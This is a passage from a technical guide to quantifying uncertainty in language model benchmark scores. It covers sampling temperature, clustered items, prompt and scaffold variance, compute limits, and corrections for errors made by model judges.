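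Researchers disagree about whether to use temperature zero. Blackwell and colleagues recommend it with a fixed seed, unless the evaluation concerns creativity or the default settings, because they rarely needed more than three repeats for a stable average with this setup. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variance. For example, if a model's chances pᵢ of answering the items on a true/false test correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-item variance σ_b² is 1/12 and the within-item variance σ_w² is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always passes the items with pᵢ above one half and always fails the others, so σ_w² falls to zero but σ_b² rises to 1/4. A single run then estimates generalized accuracy with the same uncertainty as before, and further runs no longer reduce it.

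Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six agents, one of which solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4 per cent at zero. The standard deviations between runs were 1.0 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents. Miller's advice therefore seems better for agents, and in general the definition of the measurand should include the temperature.

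### Items that come in groups

The formula for u² assumes that the items are independent of one another. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or build many variants of one problem, and a model that misunderstands the text is likely to get several of those questions wrong. Miller brought a correction from the social sciences into language model evaluation, the clustered standard error:

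u²_clustered = u² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on item i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average score. The added sum is the covariance term from the law of propagation of uncertainty, where each item has a sensitivity coefficient of 1/n.

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard uncertainty of 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. The correction made little difference on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage (0.51 against 0.46).

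For groups of equal size v, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The example assumes that its 400 items are independent. If they were instead four variants each of 100 problems, with a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty of generalized accuracy would rise from 1.9 to 3.0 points.

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that generates school maths problems from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much its scores vary when several problems share a template. Over repeated draws, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. With ten templates, nominal 95 per cent intervals that ignored the templates contained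 the right value only 51 per cent of the time.

When there are few groups, corrections based on the same data also fail. Qiu resampled whole templates, a close relative of Miller's method, and with ten templates the intervals contained the right value 85 per cent of the time. With the same approach, coverage was 53 per cent for 40 SWE-bench tasks from two software projects and zero for tasks from a single project, since one project gives no information about differences between projects. Qiu instead takes ρ from earlier results, which in GUM terms is a Type B evaluation, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (v − 1)ρ). This restored coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent for average pass rates, but it did not work well when a problem counted as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

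Evaluators often run only a random subset of a benchmark to save money. If the measurand is accuracy on all N items and they draw n of them, the between-item term is multiplied by 1 − n/N. This factor is zero when they run every item, as for benchmark accuracy, and close to one when N is much larger than n, as for generalized accuracy. If the 400 items are a random draw from a benchmark of 500, the uncertainty for the whole benchmark is 1.0 points.

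### Intervals for small benchmarks

With few items, the distribution of a score may be too far from normal for k = 2 to give 95 per cent coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this with simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 benchmarks of each size for each accuracy. The usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller benchmarks.

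The method breaks down completely at the extremes. A model that passes 20 items out of 20 gets an estimated uncertainty of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed pass rate and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 per cent. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely gives nearly the same result. For a single run with 280 passes out of 400, the normal interval is 65.5 to 74.5 per cent and the Wilson interval 65.3 to 74.3, so the choice hardly matters in a benchmark as large as the example's.

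The Wilson interval needs one independent mark per item, so applying it to the pooled marks from several runs would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow for small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage throughout. This result partly reflects the simulation's design, which drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the model assumed. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

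### Mixed and hierarchical models

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gives each item its own difficulty. In a simple version, the chance pᵢⱼ that model j passes item i satisfies

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + bᵢ

where aⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the item is. The analyst assumes that the bᵢ follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread together with the abilities. This version also assumes that items which are easy for one model are easy for the others.

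In its study of 22 models, NIST checked the method on both simulated data and real results. NIST states in *New Report*, a summary of the study, that the narrower intervals depend on a well-specified generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), and that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions. For instance, an item with an extreme estimated difficulty may have a wrong answer key. A GLMM is most useful when many models have answered the same items, because their combined results show how hard each item is.

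The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a related Bayesian method. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) arranges the data in levels, such as runs within items, items within subjects and subjects within models. The analyst assumes that the groups at each level resemble one another and chooses a prior distribution for every unknown quantity. The calculation then pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of similar groups, which is called partial pooling. The paper recommends this approach for nested data, especially with fewer than about 20 data points per group, as often happens when one attempt at a task costs hundreds of dollars. The method takes more work because the analyst has to justify the priors and check that the sampling algorithm has converged.

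In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 47 per cent of 1,257 coding items and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is 78 per cent, which they consider an overestimate because reasoning items dominate it. Their model's estimate of overall performance is halfway between the two subjects. The average weights every item equally and the model's estimate weights every subject equally, so they correspond to different measurands, and no statistical method can determine which one a user needs. Two subjects also provide very little information about how much subjects vary, so the uncertainty of the model's overall estimate depends heavily on the prior.

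For the 400 independent items in the example, neither method would add much to the simple formula.

### The population behind the items

Every figure for generalized accuracy so far depends on the assumption that the items are a random sample from a population, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Benchmark builders usually have no list of that population to sample from, unlike a pollster who draws names from a register. Zhou and colleagues took the newest public problems from a programming website, and they acknowledge that these are all the problems from one period, not a random sample. They call it an idealization to treat the problems as a sample from a wider population, and they also report the uncertainty for the fixed set of problems.

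One reply is that evaluators can state the population as an assumption. NIST argues that evaluators should adopt a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. In the example, the 1.9-point figure is then valid if the 400 items are equivalent to a random draw from all the items the same writers could have written. Readers who find this implausible can still use the 0.64-point figure for benchmark accuracy, which doesn't require a population of items.

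The evaluator can also test the assumption by ordering another 400 items from the same writers and running the model five times on each. The difference between the two scores would have a standard uncertainty of √2 × 1.9, or 2.7 points, so a difference of more than about 5.4 points would be evidence that the two sets do not come from the same population. A smaller difference would not show that the score applies to items by other writers. To test that, the evaluator would need items from several teams, and the number of teams could limit the precision, as the number of templates did in GSM-Symbolic.

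## Uncertainty from prompts, scaffolds and the computing environment

The 2,000 marks in the invented example all come from one prompt, one scaffold and one computing environment, so the evaluator needs other information to estimate the uncertainty from these choices.

### Fixing, sampling or reporting separately

An evaluator can deal with each setting in one of three ways:

- Fix the setting and name it in the measurand, which keeps it out of the uncertainty.
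- Treat the setting as a random draw from a population of acceptable ones, and add the variance of that population to the budget.
- Report the scores for several settings side by side, as a sensitivity analysis, without combining them.

Fully specifying a test setting takes a lot of detail. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web page about the benchmark, lists the conditions under which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82 per cent: the scaffold (Terminus-2), five attempts per task, a budget of one million tokens per task, and the memory and time limits. OpenAI used a specialized scaffold for the 75.1 per cent it reported for GPT-5.4, so the two scores are values of different measurands.

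Sampling settings makes sense when the claim should also hold for settings nobody tested. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompts as random because people rarely care about one exact wording. Messing treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to a drug dose, which people choose deliberately, and recommends reporting how the result changes from one value to another for such settings.

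Researchers at Princeton University also favour sensitivity reports. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites NIST's acknowledgement that the statistical analysis may leave out prompt format and environmental conditions, although both can shift results. They asked NIST to recommend that evaluators vary both and report how performance changes. However, these reports give readers several numbers and no total uncertainty. Someone has to convert the range of results to a standard uncertainty before including it in a budget.

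### Why more items do not help

Suppose that accuracy averaged over all items varies from prompt to prompt with variance σ_q². For an evaluator who uses one prompt, the variance of the mean score becomes

u² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR) + σ_q²

The last term does not contain n because every item uses the same prompt. A wording that lowers the average score lowers it just as much with 10,000 items as with 100. Averaging over V prompts divides the term by V. The same argument applies to a scaffold or a memory limit.

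Intervals calculated without σ_q² become less reliable as the benchmark grows. The table uses the example's variances, five runs per item and a σ_q of 1.5 points. Its last column gives the share of k = 2 intervals that would contain the right value if calculated without the prompt variance.

| Items | Uncertainty without prompts | Uncertainty with prompts | Coverage of the interval without prompts |
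|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 points | 4.1 points | 94% |
| 400 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points | 88% |
| 1,600 | 0.95 points | 1.8 points | 72% |
| 6,400 | 0.48 points | 1.6 points | 45% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. When language models replaced the voters as judges, nominal 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one prompt had roughly the right coverage for 100 matches, but only 78 per cent coverage for 2,000.

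Rewording a prompt also changes some items from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. When all the marks come from one prompt, the between-item variance σ_b² already includes these changes. The uncertainty budget then needs a separate entry only for the shift in the average, because an entry for the item-level changes would count them twice.

### Early findings on prompts

The first large studies found that scores depended heavily on the prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and according to Messing, accuracy varied by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes work by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), who tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another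 2024 study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

These figures are extremes, but an uncertainty budget needs a standard deviation. The gap between the best and worst prompt tends to grow as evaluators try more prompts, while the standard deviation stabilizes.

Some of the prompt sensitivity found in early studies also came from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared fixed scoring rules with a language model judge. The rules included extracting the answer from a set format and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation across templates was 28 points with the rules and 0.5 points with the judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the rules recognized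 equivalent expressions, both methods gave similarly small spreads.

Human annotators then marked a sample of the answers. They gave the same verdict on all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions. The wording affected the verdict for the rest, but gains and losses must have largely cancelled in the average. In the example's measurement model, rejecting a correct answer because of its format is a grader error and belongs in d_grader.

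### Which prompts count as equivalent

Before sampling prompts, the evaluator needs a rule for which ones belong to the population. Messing requires equivalent prompts to have the same task or scoring rubric, item content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Under this rule, Hua and colleagues' templates are not all equivalent, because some label the options with letters and others with numbers.

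In Messing's test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the share of score variance due to prompts depended heavily on which prompts were included and how incomplete responses were scored. Average accuracy for four equivalent prompts ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and prompts accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it broke off early. If Messing had included that prompt and counted those responses as wrong, the share would have risen to 70 per cent.

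An evaluator should set the rule for excluding prompts before looking at the scores. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason to exclude whichever prompt scored badly.

### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, accepting any change that leaves the right answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. This allows typing errors, stray quotation marks and irrelevant additions such as emotional phrases. In checks by a language model and human experts, 99.8 per cent of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. For four of the eight models, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy within each type of change, in percentage points averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

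| Model | Typing errors and similar | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller ones. The table supports this for typing errors, but the results for the other changes are more mixed. Stray characters and added context lowered the two commercial models' scores far less than the smallest Llama's, though GPT-5 did worst on paraphrases. The effect of formatting and wording seems to have shrunk from tens of points in 2024 to a few. Better grading may explain part of that, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

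The study also attributes to the prompt about half of the variance in most open-weight models' marks, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. This is the variance of single marks. It includes item-by-item changes that mostly cancel in an average, so it is a poor guide to the uncertainty of a benchmark score. It also includes ordinary variation between runs, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once.

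Typing errors need different treatment from paraphrases because they almost always lower the score. If the population of "similar prompts" includes hastily typed ones, the best estimate of d_prompt is negative. The evaluator then has to correct the score downwards as well as add an uncertainty, just as the laboratory corrected for buoyancy.

Measurand C requires a search for the best prompt, but which prompt scores highest can depend on the questions sampled. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. With 200 questions per sample, the prompt that most often ranked first did so in only one to three of the five samples, depending on the model and benchmark. Rankings changed mainly among prompts with similar average scores, so choosing the wrong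 one may have little effect on the final score. All three models were small and fairly old, so the study cannot show whether sensitivity to prompts has declined in newer models.

Comparisons between models can be steadier than the scores, because a prompt effect that all models share cancels in the difference. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two defensible options in dilemmas about cultural values. Different framings moved scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the order of the models stayed much the same. In *Brittlebench*, however, a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases.

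In the example, the evaluator enters 1.5 points for the choice of prompt, as a Type B evaluation. The range of 1.4 points across four prompts on MMLU suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the drop of 5.7 points for GPT-5 suggests a standard deviation of a few points. A value of 1.5 is therefore reasonable if the evaluator knows nothing more about the model.

A Type A evaluation would have needed no extra runs. The evaluator could have used a different prompt for each of the five runs and calculated the standard deviation of the scores. Part of that spread would come from ordinary variation between runs (1.4 points for one run of 400 items), whose variance the evaluator would have to subtract. A standard deviation from five values is also uncertain by about a third. But averaging over five prompts would reduce the entry from 1.5 points to 0.7.

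### Scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can move a score much further. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from public leaderboards. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. For o4-mini the gap was nearly 48 points. By comparison, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, were within 4.9 points of one another when they all used the same scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) reports differences of up to 28 points for a single model in a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

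Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, concluded that the model matters more than the scaffold. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, using both the Terminus-2 scaffold and the one made by each model's developer. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, scores spanned 45 points across models and 9 points across scaffolds. However, a wide span across models was to be expected, because they ranged from GPT-5-nano to some of the strongest models of early 2026. The gaps between leading models are much smaller, and a 9-point difference between scaffolds could easily reverse their order.

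Whether it does depends on the interaction between model and scaffold. If y is the score of one model in one scaffold, the interaction is

y − (model's average) − (scaffold's average) + (overall average)

The interaction between model and scaffold is zero if a scaffold helps or hurts every model equally. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that Kimi-K3 scored 7 points lower in the Claude Code scaffold than the model's average and the scaffold's average would predict. Such figures depend on which other models are compared, and leaving out one model reduced another combination's interaction from 4.6 points to 1.9. The effect still seems real, because choosing a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks gave better results on other tasks than choosing one scaffold for all models.

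Interactions are hard to measure in smaller studies. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models in five scaffolds followed banking rules, with 156 cases for each combination. The scaffold made a significant difference for two models and none for a third. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6 per cent) and last in one where it had to search for the rules (82.1 per cent). Even so, the overall test for an interaction was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

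### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 reanalysis

Messing applied this reasoning to the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, as part of a broader framework for dividing up the variance of a score. The leaderboard calculates its intervals from the spread between repeated trials of the same 89 tasks, so they apply to benchmark accuracy in a particular scaffold. Messing used 22,198 trials of 17 models in six scaffolds to calculate three intervals for each model's score in Terminus 2. The narrowest is the leaderboard's own, a wider one includes the choice of tasks, and the widest adds the interaction between model and scaffold. Messing estimated the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 points, using combinations of model and scaffold with matching settings.

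When the 17 models are ranked by score, the published intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs, but Messing's widest intervals overlap for all 16.

Scaffolds cause only part of the widening. If the tasks vary as much as the items in the invented example, the choice of 89 tasks alone contributes 3.8 points to the uncertainty of each score, slightly more than the scaffolds do. Testing both models on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty from the difference between their scores, but it does not remove the interaction between model and scaffold. If the two models' interactions are independent, they alone give the difference a standard uncertainty of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could be due to the scaffold. Models far apart in the ranking can still differ clearly.

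The six scaffolds are arguably not a random sample, because engineers design scaffolds and users pick the ones that work. A company that will only use Terminus 2 has no reason to include the 3.5 points in its uncertainty budget, and a company choosing between two scaffolds would learn more from both scores than from a wider interval. The 3.5 points matter for the claim that one model is better than another in whatever reasonable scaffold people use, which is how many readers interpret a leaderboard.

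In the invented example, the evaluator borrows the 3.5 points as the scaffold entry for measurand B, accuracy across comparable scaffolds. Measurand A names the scaffold, so its entry is zero. The borrowed figure covers only the interaction and leaves out any advantage that a scaffold gives to all models. That advantage cancels in a comparison of models but not in the pass rate of one model, so 3.5 points may be too low for B. The entry also depends heavily on which scaffolds count as comparable. If the population contained only the two scaffolds in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 and 34 per cent, the standard deviation would be 17 points.

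### Memory, time and software versions

Some apparent scaffold effects come from the computing environment. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that switching from OpenAI's Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the agent had been running out of time.

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Gian Segato measured the effect of memory and processor limits at Anthropic. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

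Segato then ran the same model, scaffold and tasks with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The share of runs with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 per cent at the strict limit to 2.1 per cent at three times the recommended resources and 0.5 per cent with no limit. The score hardly changed up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that it rose by almost 4 points, and the difference between the strict limit and no limit was 6 points.

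Memory above three times the recommended amount made new solutions possible. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science software, and under tight limits they run out of memory during the installation. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed with either tight or generous limits. The memory limit therefore affects whether the benchmark rewards economical programming or the use of powerful tools. These are different measurands, so an evaluator should state the limits and not treat them as noise.

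The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Segato also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure this. Segato advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings match. The experiments covered only Anthropic's models, and other models may rely more or less on resource-heavy software.

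Software on the internet also changes after a benchmark is built. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team reports in its notes on version 2.1 that changes in outside software had affected nine of the 89 tasks, and that eight others had too few resources for at least one valid solution. The team repaired 28 tasks in total, including these and others whose instructions did not match their tests. One agent's score rose by about 12 points after the repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two versions, so the defects had distorted the agents' scores much more than their ranking.

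Version 4.0 follows Segato's method. The Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that do not affect the results, including an eight-hour limit for every task. The team also numbers versions by how a change affects old scores. The first number changes when evaluators have to rerun the agents, for example because the resources changed. The second changes when they only need to regrade the old outputs, and the third when the old scores remain valid. Reporting the full version number with a score therefore identifies much of the environment.

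The evaluator in the example follows the same approach. They specify the software versions and the memory and time limits in the measurand, and check that no run crashed or timed out. The remaining differences between machines, such as rounding, mostly have random effects that appear in the variation between runs. The evaluator judges the separate entry for the environment to be negligible compared with the 1.5 points for the prompt.

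## Uncertainty from graders and answer keys

The 1,400 passes in the invented example are decisions by a language model, and some of them are wrong, so the correction d_grader needs an estimate and an uncertainty.

### Inconsistent graders, biased graders and wrong keys

An inconsistent grader gives different marks to the same output. The evaluator can measure this inconsistency by having the grader mark the same outputs several times. The errors are random, but with pass/fail marks they do not cancel over many outputs. If a grader has a 5 per cent chance of getting any mark wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will score about 86 per cent, because there are nine times as many correct outputs to fail by mistake as incorrect ones to pass. Taking the majority of three independent gradings of each output would raise the expected score to 89.4 per cent.

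A biased grader makes the same mistake every time, for example by rewarding long answers. Repeated marking cannot reveal this bias, so the evaluator has to compare the grader's marks with those of people who can judge the outputs reliably. Averaging over several graders reduces the biases that differ between them but not the biases they share.

If the answer key has an error, a grader that applies it perfectly can still mark a correct answer wrong. Every grader that follows the key makes the same mistake, so averaging over graders does not remove it, and someone has to solve the item again to find it.

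### Correcting for known error rates

Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language model judges. Let q now be the share of outputs that the judge passes and p the share that are really correct. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. (This "sensitivity" has nothing to do with sensitivity coefficients.) The judge passes some correct outputs and some incorrect ones, so

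q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator, J, is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose marks are unrelated to correctness.

In the example, experts checked 300 outputs, each from a different item. The judge passed 190 of the 200 correct ones and failed 90 of the 100 incorrect ones, so Se is 0.95, Sp is 0.90 and p is 0.60/0.85, or 0.706. The correction is only +0.6 points because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this accuracy, and they would cancel exactly at a true accuracy of 66.7 per cent. The same judge would give a model with a true accuracy of 30 per cent a score of 35.5 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 95 per cent a score of about 91 per cent. The judge therefore makes differences between models look smaller than they are.

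The propagation formula needs the derivatives of p, which are 1/J for q, −p/J for Se and (1 − p)/J for Sp. If the three inputs are independent,

u²(p) = [u²(q) + p² u²(Se) + (1 − p)² u²(Sp)] / J²

The uncertainties of Se and Sp depend on the numbers of labelled outputs. The uncertainty of sensitivity, for example, is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 1.54 points.

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution to u(p) |
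|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed, q | 0.70 | 1.90 points | 1.18 | 2.24 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 1.54 points | −0.83 | 1.28 points |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 3.00 points | 0.35 | 1.04 points |
| Combined | | | | 2.8 points |

Lee and colleagues use q(1 − q)/n for u²(q), which assumes that every output comes from a different item. With five runs per item, the evaluator must use the 1.9 points calculated earlier for generalized accuracy. That figure already includes the judge's random errors on the 2,000 outputs, so the budget has no separate entry for inconsistency. For benchmark accuracy, the first contribution falls to 0.75 points, and the judge's error rates become the largest source of uncertainty.

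Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The usual 95 per cent intervals around the raw score, which ignore the judge's mistakes, almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracies where the mistakes roughly cancelled. Intervals based on the correction had close to 95 per cent coverage. For small samples, the method adds one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate Se and Sp, so that the uncertainty is not zero when the judge has no observed mistakes.

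The evaluator can also choose how many correct and incorrect outputs to label. For accurate judges, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of incorrect to correct outputs of about

(1/q − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

This is 0.61 in the example, or 113 incorrect and 187 correct outputs out of 300, which is close to what the evaluator has.

### Error rates that differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled outputs as on the outputs being scored. Reusing error rates from one model's outputs for other models can therefore bias their corrected scores. Suppose the 100 incorrect outputs in the example came from an older model with more obvious mistakes, and the judge correctly rejects only 80 per cent of the tested model's incorrect outputs. The true accuracy is then 0.50/0.75, or 66.7 per cent, and the corrected score is 3.9 points too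 high. The budget's specificity entry is only 1.04 points because it covers the uncertainty from the small number of labels, not the difference between models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models and a correction made the error larger. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by J, so a small J magnifies the mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from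 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. A large difference warns against sharing one correction between the models, but a small one does not prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler's reporting checklist also covers whether the scores are corrected, how many labels the correction used and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. If J is low, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better result.

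### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating separate error rates. The judge marks all the outputs, people mark a random sample of m outputs that the judge has also marked, and the evaluator subtracts the average difference between the two sets of marks:

p = q − (1/m) Σⱼ (judge's markⱼ − human markⱼ)

If the labelled sample is separate from the outputs behind q, the variance of this estimate is u²(q) plus the variance of the differences divided by m. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human marks:

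p = (mean human mark) + λ(q − q_m)

Here q_m is the judge's pass rate on the labelled sample, and the evaluator chooses λ to minimize the uncertainty. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from the human marks alone. A poor judge leads to a small λ, so the result relies mostly on the human marks.

The methods can be compared in the example if the 300 labelled outputs are randomly sampled from 300 further items, with one output per item. The judge's error rates are unchanged.

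| Method | Standard uncertainty of p |
|---|---|
| Judge's marks, corrected for error rates | 2.8 points |
| 300 human marks alone | 2.6 points |
| PPI | 2.4 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.55) | 1.9 points |

The 300 human marks alone give a smaller uncertainty than the corrected score from the judge's 2,000 marks. The judge's marks cover only 400 items, a third more than the people marked, and the correction magnifies the uncertainty. If the judge could mark outputs from an unlimited number of items, the uncertainty of the corrected score would fall to about 1.7 points. PPI++ gives the smallest uncertainty, partly because it uses the results from all 700 items.

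Even with unlimited items, a judge has to be quite accurate before the correction is worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging seems to be easier.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. Their proof assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues object that evaluators often collect labels in advance, from outputs with a different accuracy. If only half of the labelled outputs in the example had been correct, the judge's pass rate on them would have been 2.5 percentage points too high on average. PPI would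 then give 67.5 per cent instead of 70.6, while the error-rate correction would still be right as long as Se and Sp had not changed.

The choice therefore depends on where the labels come from. PPI++ is better when people have marked a random sample of the tested model's own outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends marking such a sample to check a judge. The error-rate correction can use older labels, but then the evaluator needs evidence that the error rates still apply. Neither method fully corrects for a bad judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval.

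### Why two studies of judges disagree

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much judges matter. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the same five models mark all the answers from 1 to 10. They divided the variance of a model's average score into four parts:

u² = σ_item²/n + σ_run²/(nm) + σ_res²/(nmK) + (σ_judge²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

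Here n is the number of questions, m the number of answers to each and K the number of judges, drawn from a panel of K_tot. The residual variance, σ_res², includes the judges' inconsistency. The last term comes from constant differences in strictness between judges and, like the prompt variance, does not shrink with more questions.

With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94 per cent of the variance for every model. For GPT-5.2, it contributed a standard deviation of 0.58 points on the ten-point scale, and all other sources together contributed 0.13. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place when it was the judge, although the panel as a whole ranked it last.

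Their remedy is to rotate the judges so that each marks an equal share of the answers, which cancels the differences in strictness without adding judge calls. With five calls per question, a single judge picked a different winner than the full panel did 51 per cent of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20 per cent.

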